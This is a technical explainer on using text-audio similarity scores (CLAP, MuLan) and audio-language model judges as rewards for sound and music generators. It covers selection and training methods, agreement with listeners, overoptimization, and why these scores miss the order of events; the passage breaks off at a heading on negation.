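# Text-audio similarity scores and audio-language model judges as rewards for sound and music generation

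## Prompt adherence and automatic rewards for audio generators

A text-to-audio generator turns a written prompt, such as "a dog barks, then a car starts", into a short sound recording. Some systems also let the user set the length in seconds. Text-to-music generators do the same with prompts that name a genre, a mood or some instruments. *TangoFlux* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) describes a fairly typical open system of the same name. The system takes a text and a duration and generates up to 30 seconds of stereo sound at 44.1 kHz (the sampling rate of a CD) in about 3.7 seconds on one graphics card. Like most current systems, it starts from random noise and refines it step by step, guided by the text. Different starting noise gives a different clip, so one prompt can produce many clips, some of which match the text better than others. Developers increasingly use an automatic score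 of that match to pick out the better clips or to train the generator to make more of them.

### Adherence and quality

Prompt adherence is how far the audio contains what the text asks for, regardless of sound quality. For the dog-and-car prompt, a bark followed by an engine adheres even if the clip is buried in hiss, while a clean recording of a barking dog with no car does not. Researchers who run listening tests usually ask about adherence and sound quality separately, and report them as relevance (REL) and overall quality (OVL).

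In *RELATE*, Kanamori, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) collected separate ratings for whether every sound in the text occurs (event presence) and whether the sounds occur in the requested sequence (event order). They told listeners to ignore order when rating presence. If the text describes a dog barking and then a car starting, a clip with those sounds reversed would therefore get full marks for presence and close to zero for order.

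Generators with similar audio quality can differ in how closely they follow the prompt. In Hung and colleagues' listening test of four systems, Stable Audio Open and Tango 2 had the same average rank for quality (2.4), but Tango 2 ranked 1.9 for relevance and Stable Audio Open 3.3. Training can also improve adherence without changing quality much. In *Improving Text-to-Audio Instruction Following*, Kuan, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a TangoFlux model for event presence and order. Listeners' relevance ratings rose from 3.39 to 4.28 on a five-point scale, while quality ratings barely changed (3.38 before, 3.39 after). The test had only three raters and 50 samples, but a difference that large is unlikely to be noise. Adherence also has more room for improvement than quality, if Kanamori and colleagues are right that recent models make high-quality audio but often leave out part of the prompt.

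### Why developers want an automatic score

The obvious way to measure adherence is to ask people. In the RELATE test, each listener saw a text, heard a clip, and answered "How well does the text description match the audio?" on a scale from 0 to 10, with written guidance for five of the points (2 meant significant discrepancies, 8 a few minor ones). The organizers included deliberately mismatched pairs and excluded listeners who rated those too highly. About four people rated each pair, according to *Human-CLAP* (2025), which reuses the data. Such tests are expensive and slow, and Kanamori and colleagues add that scores from different listening tests are not comparable, so a developer who changes a generator has to include the old version in the new test.

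Training makes the problem much worse because so many clips need scores. Hung and colleagues ran five rounds of training, and in each round they generated five clips for each of 20,000 prompts and scored all 100,000. At four ratings per clip, one round would take 400,000 human ratings, whereas the whole relevance part of RELATE has 17,760 after screening. Hung and colleagues did use human raters for the final comparison between finished systems, but only on 50 prompts. Speed also matters because in some training methods the next update cannot start until the current clips have been scored.

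### Two kinds of reward

A reward is the number that a training or selection procedure is designed to increase. For prompt adherence, developers mostly use either a text-audio similarity score or a score from an audio-language model judge.

One automatic reward is a similarity score. Researchers train two neural networks together on captioned recordings, one to encode text and one to encode audio, until a recording and its caption get similar codes. To score a new clip, the developer encodes the clip and the prompt and computes how similar the two codes are. The usual encoders for general sound belong to a family called CLAP (contrastive language-audio pretraining), and their score is called a CLAPScore. For music, Google has used its own pair, MuLan. The score reduces the whole clip and the whole prompt to one comparison, which takes little compute. Some developers combine it with other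 terms. *Investigating Group Relative Policy Optimization for Diffusion Transformer based Text-to-Audio Generation* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two measures of how closely the output resembles real recordings.

The other kind of reward comes from a judge, an audio-language model (a language model that accepts sound as input) that scores generated clips. In *Resonate*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the model Qwen2.5-Omni a clip and ask whether it contains the sound events in the prompt. Their reward is the probability the model assigns to "yes" relative to "no". Kuan and colleagues instead ask about each event and then ask for the order in which the events occur. The *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026) describes a less direct training method, in which an audio-understanding model first writes a caption for each generated clip. A judge can in principle check a particular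 detail of the prompt, though whether it does so correctly has to be tested. A single similarity score has no obvious way to check such a detail.

### Four ways to use a score

The simplest way to use a reward is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the generator unchanged. The developer generates N clips for a prompt, scores them, and keeps the top one. When Hung and colleagues did this with CLAP, TangoFlux's average CLAPScore rose from 0.480 with one clip to 0.494 with the best of five and 0.502 with the best of fifteen. Most of the gain came early, and each further gain requires generating more clips for every request. They picked the clips with one CLAP checkpoint (a saved version of the trained encoders) and reported the score from another. This is better than using the same checkpoint for both, though two closely related checkpoints probably share many of their mistakes.

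A developer can also fine-tune the generator on its own top-scoring clips, so that it produces such clips without the search. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on language models, calls this rejection sampling and shows that the selection rule matters. In his example, five prompts have four outputs each. Taking the best five outputs overall gives a higher average reward than taking the best output for each prompt, but it picks two outputs for the third prompt and none for the fifth. For audio, selecting the best clips overall would presumably mean training mostly on the prompts the generator already handles well.

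Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on both preferred and rejected clips, whereas fine-tuning on winners discards the rejected ones. The developer collects pairs of clips for the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and keeps a frozen copy of the generator as a reference. Training makes the preferred clip more likely and the rejected clip less likely, relative to the frozen copy, with the largest adjustments for pairs that the generator currently ranks in the wrong order. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method for language models, using preferences from people. For audio, an automatic score can supply the ranking. Hung and colleagues treat the clip with the highest CLAPScore among five as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected.

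A generator like TangoFlux does not directly give the probability of a clip, so Hung and colleagues use its prediction error on the clip as a stand-in. Because only the gap between the errors on the winning and losing clips counts, both errors can grow as long as the loser's grows faster. Both grew in their runs, so they added a term that holds down the error on the winner.

Training on rejected clips as well as preferred ones seems to help. Kuan and colleagues used the same judge to compare fine-tuning on preferred clips alone with DPO, which uses both. On prompts from AudioCaps, a standard set of captioned recordings, their starting model got all the events in the right order 67.1% of the time (as counted by a larger judge from the same family). Fine-tuning on preferred clips alone left that figure at 67.1%, and DPO raised it to 71.0%.

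Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does away with pairs. For each prompt the generator produces a group of G clips with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each clip gets an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes clips with a positive advantage more likely and clips with a negative one less likely. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that using the group's mean as the baseline removes the need for a critic, a second large network that estimates the baseline in other methods. The procedure also limits how much a single update can change the probabilities and penalizes drift from the starting model. Li and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps with groups of 24 clips. They had to add noise during generation because GRPO needs each generation step to have a probability that training can raise or lower, and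 the usual sampler for this type of model is deterministic once the starting noise is fixed.

Because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, a difference too small for anyone to hear can influence training as much as a large one. For example, four clips that score 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 have advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Four clips that score 0.299, 0.300, 0.300 and 0.301 get the same advantages. The basic form of DPO on ranked pairs has a similar weakness, since each pair records which clip won but not by how much.

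### Measuring agreement with listeners

To check whether a score can be trusted, researchers compare it with human ratings of the same clips or systems, usually using three correlation measures. Each ranges from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), with 0 meaning no relation.

The linear correlation coefficient (LCC, also known as Pearson's r) measures how close the points come to a straight line when one plots the scores $x_i$ against the ratings $y_i$:

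$$\mathrm{LCC} = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The rank correlation (SRCC, Spearman's) is the same formula applied to ranks, so it ignores the size of the gaps. Kendall's tau looks at every possible pair of items and counts the pairs that score and listeners put in the same order, C, and in opposite orders, D. With n items and no ties,

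$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The results of Hung and colleagues are a small example. The relevance column gives ratings standardized to remove differences in listeners' averages and spreads.

| Generator | CLAPScore | Listeners' relevance |
|---|---|---|
| TangoFlux | 0.480 | 0.69 |
| Tango 2 | 0.447 | 0.16 |
| AudioLDM 2 | 0.419 | −0.49 |
| Stable Audio Open | 0.291 | −0.36 |

The CLAPScore and listener rankings have the same top two systems but differ on which is worst. Five of the six pairs are in the same order, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. SRCC is 0.80 and LCC is 0.69. With only four systems, a single swap is enough to lower tau and SRCC this far below 1, and the two columns come from different sets of prompts, so these numbers illustrate the arithmetic but are weak evidence about CLAP. Tau is typically lower than SRCC on the same data, as it is here, so a tau from one study shouldn't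 be compared with an SRCC from another.

Kendall's tau can also measure event order within a clip, and Kuan and colleagues use it this way. If a prompt specifies three sounds in order and the last two are swapped in the clip, two of the three pairs are in the right order and tau is 1/3.

### Overoptimization

All four uses assume that a higher score means a better match, which tends to be true only up to a point. Overoptimization, or reward hacking, means raising the reward past the point where the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which true quality must fall as the reward rises. The looser definition is more practical for audio, because it is hard to distinguish a plateau from a slight decline in a listening test with 50 clips.

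The standard measurements come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a fixed "gold" reward model played the part of human raters, and the experimenters optimized against a separate proxy, both by best-of-N sampling and by reinforcement learning. As Aouad and colleagues summarize the result, gold reward at first grows roughly with the square root of the distance between the optimized model and the original, then declines beyond some distance. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another.)

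Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimized generator does get higher scores on new prompts, but the score is only an approximation. Any imperfect score rates some clips too highly, and a procedure that searches for high scores will find those clips along with the good ones. These errors matter more as the procedure searches harder.

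For this reason, a score can be adequate for comparing systems and still be a poor target for training. A comparison between systems averages over many clips (886 prompts for the CLAPScores above), which shrinks the error about thirtyfold if the errors on single clips are independent. Training acts on differences between individual clips, so it doesn't benefit from this averaging. Agreement with listeners is much weaker at that level. The better of the two CLAP models that Kanamori and colleagues tested reached a tau of 0.242 with listeners' relevance ratings. Ignoring ties, this means it ordered about 62% of pairs of clips as the listeners did, compared with 50% by chance. That figure mixes clips from different prompts and generators. Best-of-N, DPO and GRPO all compare clips that one generator made for one prompt, and these are probably harder to order correctly.

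Errors that are always in the same direction are worse than random ones because averaging does not remove them. Suppose a score is too high for clips with a loud bark and no car when the prompt asks for both. If four finished systems make such clips about equally often, their ranking hardly changes. But a generator trained on that score will learn to make more of them.

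## How CLAP and MuLan score a sound against a sentence

The clips that a similarity score overrates depend on how its two encoders turn sound and text into numbers and on what their training rewarded. An example input is a ten-second clip in which a dog barks and then a car starts, paired with the prompt "a dog barks, then a car starts".

### From a clip and a prompt to one number

LAION-CLAP is a widely used open version of CLAP from LAION, a nonprofit that releases datasets and models. *Large-scale Contrastive Language-Audio Pretraining with Feature Fusion and Keyword-to-Caption Augmentation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes its design. The software first converts the clip to one channel at 48,000 samples per second. It then computes a mel spectrogram, a grid of numbers giving the sound's energy in each of 64 frequency bands at each moment. A new column starts every 480 samples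 (10 milliseconds), so a 10-second clip becomes about 1,000 columns of 64 numbers.

Mixing the sound down to one channel removes stereo position, so the score can't reward a generator for making the car pass from left to right, even if the prompt asks for that. Microsoft's CLAP models only use frequencies between 50 and 8,000 Hz, so anything higher, such as much of the sizzle of a cymbal, has no effect on their scores.

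The spectrogram goes into the audio encoder, a neural network called HTSAT, which outputs 768 numbers for the whole clip. Somewhere along the way, an encoder like this has to collapse the time axis, usually by averaging. This step is called pooling. If $h_1, \dots, h_T$ are the vectors for successive moments, the pooled vector is

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. If each $h_t$ described only the sound at moment t, a clip with the car first and the dog second would have the same $\bar{h}$. In practice each vector also reflects the surrounding sound, so the vectors for the engine can contain some information about the bark before it. The average can therefore preserve order, but only if the encoder has learned to put it into the individual vectors. Averaging also dilutes short sounds, as Primus, Schmid and Widmer (2025) point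 out in *TACOS*. A half-second bark supplies only 5% of the terms in a ten-second average.

Meanwhile the prompt goes through a text encoder. LAION-CLAP uses RoBERTa, a language model that had already learned from large amounts of ordinary text. It accepts up to 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) and also outputs 768 numbers. Two small networks, one for each side, then map the audio and text vectors to 512 numbers each. This is the projection into the shared space. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two projected vectors, $e_a$ for the audio and $e_t$ for the text:

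$$s(a,t) = \frac{e_a \cdot e_t}{\lVert e_a \rVert \, \lVert e_t \rVert}$$

The cosine ranges from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the lengths of the vectors. A CLAPScore is this cosine, though some researchers replace negative values with zero.

MuLan uses the same approach for music. In most of the experiments in *MuLan* (Huang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), the audio encoder is a ResNet-50, a network originally designed for images. It treats the spectrogram as a grayscale picture and averages over both time and frequency. The text encoder is BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, and the shared space has only 128 dimensions.

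### What the training rewards

Before training, the two projected vectors have nothing to do with each other. Each training step takes a batch of N captioned recordings and computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ between every clip i and every caption j. Training then adjusts both encoders to reduce a loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

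The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for clip i out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of picking the right clip for caption i, which is why the loss is called symmetric. The temperature τ controls how strongly a gap in similarity affects these probabilities, and training adjusts it along with the encoders. (Microsoft's papers multiply by the temperature instead of dividing by it, so the published values don't mean the same thing.)

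Here is a batch of three pairs with invented similarities:

| | "A dog barks, then a car starts" | "Rain falls on a roof" | "A crowd applauds" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and car clip | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Rain clip | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Applause clip | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

With τ = 0.1, the three entries in the first row become $e^5$, $e^1$ and $e^2$, or 148.4, 2.7 and 7.4. The right caption therefore gets a probability of 148.4/158.5, or 0.94. The right captions for the rain and applause clips get 0.71 and 0.60, lower because rain and applause sound similar. In the columns, which match captions to clips, the right clips get 0.96, 0.60 and 0.67. The loss is the average of the six negative logarithms, about 0.31. Random guessing would give log 3, or 1.10.

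A model could ignore the word "then" and still reach a loss close to zero on this batch, because no other caption mentions a dog or a car. The order of the sounds affects the loss only if the batch also contains a caption like "a car starts, then a dog barks".

Real batches are much larger, up to 4,608 pairs for LAION-CLAP, but the loss still rewards learning order far less than telling rain from applause. Suppose a model is blind to order but otherwise perfect, and a batch contains both the dog-car pair and a car-dog pair. The model can't tell the two clips or the two captions apart, so four of the 9,216 terms in the loss stay at a probability of one half. Each adds log 2, about 0.69, and together they raise the average loss by 0.0003. In batches without both pairs, being blind to order adds nothing to the loss.

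The training captions probably further weaken the score's sensitivity to the order of sounds. *T-CLAP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the datasets contain too few clips with similar sounds in a different order, and that captions made from keywords don't give the order. LAION-CLAP's largest training set has about 2.5 million clips, of which 1.9 million come from AudioSet, which has labels such as "dog" and "car" but no sentences. Wu and colleagues turned these labels into captions with a fixed template or a language model. The language model had only the labels to work from, so any order described in these captions, which make up about three quarters of the set, is a guess.

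Cropping is another problem, and it affects event presence as well as order. In *CLAP*, Elizalde, Deshmukh and colleagues (2022) trained the first Microsoft model on a random 5-second segment of each longer clip but left the caption unchanged. About a third of their pairs came from AudioCaps, where clips last ten seconds. A random half of the dog-and-car clip could easily contain the bark and no car, and training would still treat it as a perfect match for the full sentence. This probably makes the encoders more tolerant of missing events, which a developer doesn't want in a reward.

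The encoders might still learn order during training, even though they can reach a low loss without it. Elizalde, Deshmukh and Wang (2023), in *Natural Language Supervision for General-Purpose Audio Representations*, switched to GPT-2 as the text encoder and hypothesized that it puts more emphasis on word order. Encoding order in the text vector wouldn't be enough on its own, because the cosine can reflect order only if the audio vector also encodes it in a compatible way.

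If the argument is right, the solution is to make order matter in every batch. Yuan and colleagues generate a reordered version of the caption for many clips and add a loss term that compares each of these clips with only the original and reordered captions. A model that ignores order then incurs a penalty of 0.69 on each of these clips, instead of 0.0003 in an occasional batch. Primus and colleagues avoid pooling by training a model that keeps a separate vector for roughly every 20 milliseconds of audio.

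### How the models differ

"CLAP" refers to several models with different encoders and training data, and there are now open alternatives to MuLan.

| Model | Audio encoder | Text encoder | Training data | Audio length in training | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-CLAP | HTSAT | RoBERTa | Up to 2.5 million pairs | 10 s | Yes |
| Microsoft CLAP 2022 | CNN14 | BERT | 128,010 pairs | 5 s | Yes |
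| Microsoft CLAP 2023 | HTSAT, trained on 22 tasks | GPT-2 | 4.6 million pairs | 7 s | Yes |
| MuLan | ResNet-50 or AST | BERT | 44 million music clips (370,000 hours) | 10 s | No |
| MuQ-MuLan | MuQ | XLM-RoBERTa | 130,000 hours of music | 10 s | Yes |
| CLaMP 3 | Transformer on MERT features | XLM-RoBERTa | 2.31 million pairs, 1.56 million with audio | Up to 640 s | Yes |

Differences in training text probably matter as much as differences in architecture. Microsoft's 2023 collection includes speech, music and sound effects alongside captioned recordings of everyday sounds. MuLan's text comes from the titles, tags, descriptions and comments of internet music videos, and from the names of playlists that include them. Huang and colleagues filtered out much of the text that had nothing to do with music, but did not filter playlist names such as "Latin workout". These names give some information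 about a track's style and mood, but very little about what happens at a particular moment in it.

Google has not released MuLan, so developers elsewhere can't use the same reward. *MusicLM* (2023) describes a Google music generator that uses a frozen copy of MuLan to represent music and text, and MusicRL later fine-tuned that generator with MuLan as one of its rewards. If MuLan's vector for a prompt leaves out a detail, that detail could be missing from both the generator's input and the score.

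Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MuQ*, built a similar open model, MuQ-MuLan. They limited its text to descriptors such as genre, mood, instrument, tempo and keywords, and tested it by matching music clips to tags it had not been specifically trained to predict. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a clip with a given tag scores above a clip without it. MuQ-MuLan reached 79.3%, against 78.2% for MuLan (a figure taken from the MuLan paper), 75.9% for Microsoft CLAP 2023 and 73.9% for the best LAION checkpoint they tried. This is some reason to prefer MuQ-MuLan for music, but a tag is much simpler than a typical prompt, and clips with and without a tag are easier to tell apart than several clips generated from the same prompt.

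*CLaMP 3* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers much longer pieces. It represents each 5-second segment as one vector, passes up to 128 of these through a transformer, and only then averages them. In principle, this lets the encoder represent how a piece develops over several minutes. The training text is more of a concern. A language model wrote it from web pages found by searching for each title and artist, and it includes both background information and descriptions of the music. In a test on 1,000 recordings, one variant matched audio to background text about twice as well (a mean reciprocal rank of 0.118, where 1 is perfect) as to general descriptions (0.064). Prompts for a music generator are more like the descriptions.

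### Choices that change the number

Reproducing a score requires knowing the checkpoint as well as the model family. Microsoft's software package offers the 2022 and 2023 versions. LAION has two default checkpoints and several others, including three larger ones trained on data that includes music and speech. The choice of checkpoint also affects which kinds of sound the reward handles well. When Wu and colleagues added LAION's own collection of 630,000 pairs to LAION-CLAP's training, the share of AudioCaps captions for which the right clip ranked first fell from 36.7% to 32.7%, but on Clotho, another captioned dataset, it rose from 12.0% to 15.6%.

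The wording of the text also matters. Elizalde and colleagues tried several templates for classifying everyday sounds with the 2022 Microsoft model. On the same recordings and labels, accuracy was 78.6% with "i can hear [class label]" and 82.6% with "this is a sound of [class label]". They also capped text at 100 characters, so a long prompt may lose its last event before the encoder processes it.

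Some researchers set negative cosines to zero, as *Human-CLAP* does, following an earlier score for image captions. This doesn't affect clips that match reasonably well, but it erases the differences among bad ones, so clips at −0.05 and −0.30 both score zero. If every clip in a GRPO group has a negative cosine, there are then no differences to learn from. In DPO, the choice of the rejected clip becomes arbitrary when several clips tie at zero. There seems to be little reason to set negative cosines to zero when the score is a reward.

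Multiplying every score by a positive constant, or adding a constant, is harmless when the score is the only reward. Best-of-N picks the same clip, and GRPO's normalization cancels the change. The scale matters when a developer adds a second reward. In *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) combined the MuLan cosine with a predicted quality rating from 1 to 5, and got the best results in preliminary experiments after rescaling quality to between 0 and 1. If two clips differ by 0.1 in cosine and by 0.5 in predicted quality, the quality difference counts five times as much in a plain sum. Rescaling shrinks it to 0.125, which is close to the cosine difference.

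Users must also decide how to handle clip length, since most of these encoders take 10 seconds of audio or less and TangoFlux can generate 30. If a clip is too short, LAION-CLAP repeats it as many times as will fit and fills the remainder with silence. A 3-second clip with one bark therefore reaches the encoder as 9 seconds with three barks, which no longer matches a prompt for a single bark.

For clips longer than 10 seconds, the basic version of LAION-CLAP trains on a random 10-second excerpt. A scoring script that does the same can give the same clip a different score on each run, and the excerpt may miss the sound the sentence describes. The "fusion" version compresses the whole clip into 10 seconds, takes three random excerpts from the beginning, middle and end, and merges all four inside the encoder. LAION recommends its fusion checkpoints for audio of variable length.

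Another option is to cut the clip into segments and average their scores. Cideron and colleagues split each 30-second piece into three 10-second segments, score each one against the full prompt, and take the mean. Reordering the segments doesn't change the reward, no matter how good the encoder is. If the prompt asks for a piano introduction followed by drums, the opening segment is also at a disadvantage because it is compared with a sentence that mentions drums.

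Huang and colleagues average the segments' vectors instead of their scores, which gives different numbers. Let $e_t$ be the text vector, scaled to length 1, and $\bar{e}$ the mean of the segment vectors, each also of length 1. The mean of the scores is $e_t \cdot \bar{e}$, while the score of the mean vector is

$$\frac{e_t \cdot \bar{e}}{\lVert \bar{e} \rVert}$$

The length of $\bar{e}$ is at most 1 and shrinks as the segments become more different from each other. Three segments that score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 average 0.30 by the first method. If $\bar{e}$ has length 0.8, the second method gives 0.30/0.8 = 0.375. Averaging vectors therefore favors varied pieces, at least when scores are positive. Neither method takes the order of the segments into account.

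### Why scores from different checkpoints are not comparable

A cosine of 0.5 can mean different degrees of match in different models, even though all cosines lie between −1 and 1. The loss depends only on how far matched pairs score above mismatched ones, relative to the temperature, so it doesn't determine where the scores sit in that range.

One can show this by modifying a trained model. Take encoders whose vectors all have length 1, multiply every vector by $\sqrt{1-c}$, and attach the same extra number, $\sqrt{c}$, to each. The lengths are still 1, and each similarity s becomes

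$$s' = (1-c)\,s + c$$

With c = 0.5, the first row of the example batch changes from 0.50, 0.10 and 0.20 to 0.75, 0.55 and 0.60. Halving the temperature as well, from 0.1 to 0.05, leaves every probability in the loss unchanged. The original and modified models have the same loss and rank all clips identically. But the modified model scores the dog-and-car clip at 0.55 for the caption about rain, which is higher than the original model's 0.50 for the correct caption.

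The spread of the scores is just as arbitrary. Suppose that, in a batch of 4,608, all the wrong captions have the same similarity to a clip. The right caption gets a probability of 0.97 if its similarity is higher by twelve times the temperature, which is 0.60 at a temperature of 0.05 but only 0.12 at a temperature of 0.01. Different checkpoints learn different temperatures, from different data and batch sizes, so we have no reason to expect their scores to be comparable.

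The *Human-CLAP* tests give some indirect evidence that different CLAP models don't score on the same scale. The LAION and Microsoft models' scores had almost identical correlations with listeners' ratings, but their mean squared errors against those ratings, rescaled to between 0 and 1, were 0.068 and 0.078. Because the correlations were nearly equal, most of that gap has to come from a difference in the average or spread of the scores.

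A threshold such as "keep clips above 0.4" therefore has to be set again for each checkpoint, ideally by scoring some known matches and mismatches. Hung and colleagues computed the CLAPScores of TangoFlux and Tango 2 in the same way, so those scores can be compared with each other, but not with scores from MuLan or another CLAP checkpoint.

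## Why similarity scores miss order, negation and number

A CLAP model can reach a low training loss without learning what a caption says about the sounds it names. If a model does this in practice, a clip could score well even if it omits some events or reverses their order. That risk is one reason Kuan and colleagues trained with a judge instead. Researchers have tested for this problem by changing a caption's meaning while keeping most of its words.

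### The 2023 experiments on word order

The early tests come from *Audio-Text Models Do Not Yet Leverage Natural Language* by Wu, Nieto and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that built LAION-CLAP. They trained a then-typical model, which pooled audio over time, on 123,000 captioned clips. They then trained a second copy on the same clips, keeping only the nouns and verbs in the captions. With full sentences as queries, the first model ranked the right AudioCaps clip in its top ten 79.8% of the time, compared with 79.6% for the copy. On Clotho, the copy did slightly better, at 52.4% against 50.5%.

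This could just mean that finding a clip in these datasets rarely requires the other words. So they swapped the clauses in the test captions containing "before", "after", "then" or "followed by", turning "a dog barks before a car starts" into "a car starts before a dog barks". The swapped captions found the original clips at least as often as the correct ones did. In another test, they exchanged only the words "before" and "after" in 176 captions. The true caption was closer to the clip than the altered one about half the time, the same as guessing.

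Adding 50,000 synthetic clips with a known order did not help this model, which still reached only 51% in Wu and colleagues' tests. A version with a small transformer in place of the pooling improved from 55% to 68%, but it was worse at ordinary retrieval, with 73.0% of AudioCaps clips in the top ten compared with 79.0% for the model with pooling.

They concluded that pooling was an inherent limitation. I think that is probably only part of the explanation, since later models that also produce one vector per clip do much better.

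The synthetic captions joined random pairs of sounds, so few training batches would have contained the same two sounds in both orders. Order would therefore rarely have helped match a clip to its caption.

*BRACE* (2025), a benchmark for judging audio captions, similarly describes CLAP scores as depending on the words for prominent sounds and hardly at all on whether the caption is grammatical.

### Order and attributes in CompA

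*CompA* (Ghosh, Seth and colleagues, 2023) introduced a stricter test, built mostly from real recordings. Its order part has 400 items, each with two clips of the same two sounds in opposite orders and two captions that use the same words in a different order. In 100 of these items, a third clip has the sounds overlapping and comes with its own caption. The attribute part has 200 items that swap which source does what, as in "a crowd speaks and a man cheers" and "a crowd cheers and a man speaks".

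Call the clips $A_0$ and $A_1$ and their captions $C_0$ and $C_1$. A model gets the text score for an item if it picks the right caption for both clips:

$$s(C_0,A_0) > s(C_1,A_0) \quad\text{and}\quad s(C_1,A_1) > s(C_0,A_1)$$

It gets the audio score if it picks the right clip for both captions:

$$s(C_0,A_0) > s(C_0,A_1) \quad\text{and}\quad s(C_1,A_1) > s(C_1,A_0)$$

The group score requires all four inequalities.

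Random scores would satisfy each pair of inequalities 25% of the time. For items with three clips, the probability is 1 in 27, which lowers chance on the order part to 19.7% for the text and audio scores. Chance for the group score is about 12.9% when the three-clip items are included. Ghosh and colleagues give 16.7%, which is the value for items with two clips.

Kuan, Chang and Lee (2026), in *AQAScore*, ran five LAION-CLAP checkpoints through the test (all values are percentages):

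| LAION-CLAP checkpoint | Order: text | Order: audio | Order: group | Attribute: text | Attribute: audio | Attribute: group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 630k-best | 21.5 | 9.25 | 4.5 | 35.5 | 17.3 | 11.2 |
| 630k + AudioSet | 19.5 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 34.5 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Music + speech | 17.5 | 5.25 | 2.5 | 34.5 | 9.1 | 7.6 |
| Music + AudioSet | 14.75 | 7.5 | 2.25 | 37.1 | 11.2 | 9.1 |
| Music + speech + AudioSet | 15.25 | 4.5 | 1.75 | 31.0 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
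| Chance | 19.7 | 19.7 | 12.9 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| People | 90.6 | 91.2 | 87.4 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 79.8 |

The text scores are close to chance on order and somewhat above it on attributes. The audio and group scores are below chance everywhere, and far below it on order.

### Why the scores fall below chance

A result below chance might suggest that the models prefer the wrong order, but they can get there even if they represent order correctly. Suppose $A_0$ has the dog first and $A_1$ has the car first. All the vectors have length 1, and the clips and captions overlap in only two of their 512 coordinates. The first of these stands for dog and car sounds in general, and the second is positive for dog-first and negative for car-first:

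$$A_0 = (0.60,\ 0.02) \qquad A_1 = (0.50,\ -0.02)$$

$$C_0 = (0.72,\ 0.05) \qquad C_1 = (0.70,\ -0.05)$$

The second coordinate has the right sign in all four vectors. The similarities are:

| | Dog-first caption | Car-first caption |
|---|---|---|
| Dog-first clip | 0.433 | 0.419 |
| Car-first clip | 0.359 | 0.351 |

The dog-first caption has the higher similarity to both clips, so one of the two choices is wrong and the text score is zero. The dog-first clip also has the higher similarity to both captions, so the audio score is zero too. The order coordinate changes each similarity by only 0.001, while small differences in the first coordinate change it by much more.

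Any four similarities can be split up in the same way:

$$s(C_0,A_0) = m+p+q+r \qquad s(C_1,A_0) = m-p+q-r$$

$$s(C_0,A_1) = m+p-q-r \qquad s(C_1,A_1) = m-p-q+r$$

Here $m$ is the average, $p$ is the advantage of the first caption regardless of the clip, $q$ is the advantage of the first clip regardless of the caption, and $r$ is the part that depends on the right match. Under CompA's rules, the text score requires $r > |p|$, the audio score requires $r > |q|$, and the group score requires both. In the example, $p$ is 0.0055, $q$ is 0.0355 and $r$ is 0.0015.

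With random scores, p, q and r are equally likely to be the largest in size, and r is positive half the time, so chance is 1/4 for the text and audio scores and 1/6 for the group score. A CLAP model scores below chance if p or q is usually larger in size than r.

Two clips with identical vectors would have q = r = 0, so the same caption would score higher for both and the text score would be zero. Two captions with identical vectors would likewise make the audio score zero. Since the audio scores in the table are much lower than the text scores, nearly identical caption vectors are probably the bigger problem. This is plausible because the two captions share almost all their words, whereas the clips are separate recordings with different dogs and background noise. Music models seem to have the same weakness, as four of them ranked swapped captions at chance in *Don't CLAP* (2026).

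The audio score is more relevant for a reward, because best-of-N, DPO and GRPO all compare several clips against one prompt. A clip with a clearer bark will often outscore one with the right order. Such differences might average out over many comparisons and leave a weak push towards the right order, but only if r is positive on average. Yuan and colleagues tested this with clips that join the same sounds in opposite orders. Given one caption and two such clips, LAION-CLAP chose correctly 53.2% of the time and Microsoft's 2023 model 44.1%. Training a generator on LAION-CLAP's scores would therefore barely teach it order, and using the Microsoft model's scores might teach it the wrong order.

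Newer embedding models do better. *ReasonAudio* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested OmniEmbed-7B, which other researchers had adapted from the audio-language model Qwen2.5-Omni. Given two clips that both contained the right sounds, OmniEmbed-7B chose the one with the sounds in the right order 67.5% of the time. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 85.0% on the same choices. The test had only 40 queries, so the gap is uncertain, but it suggests that a model loses some information about order when it compresses a clip into one vector.

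### Negation

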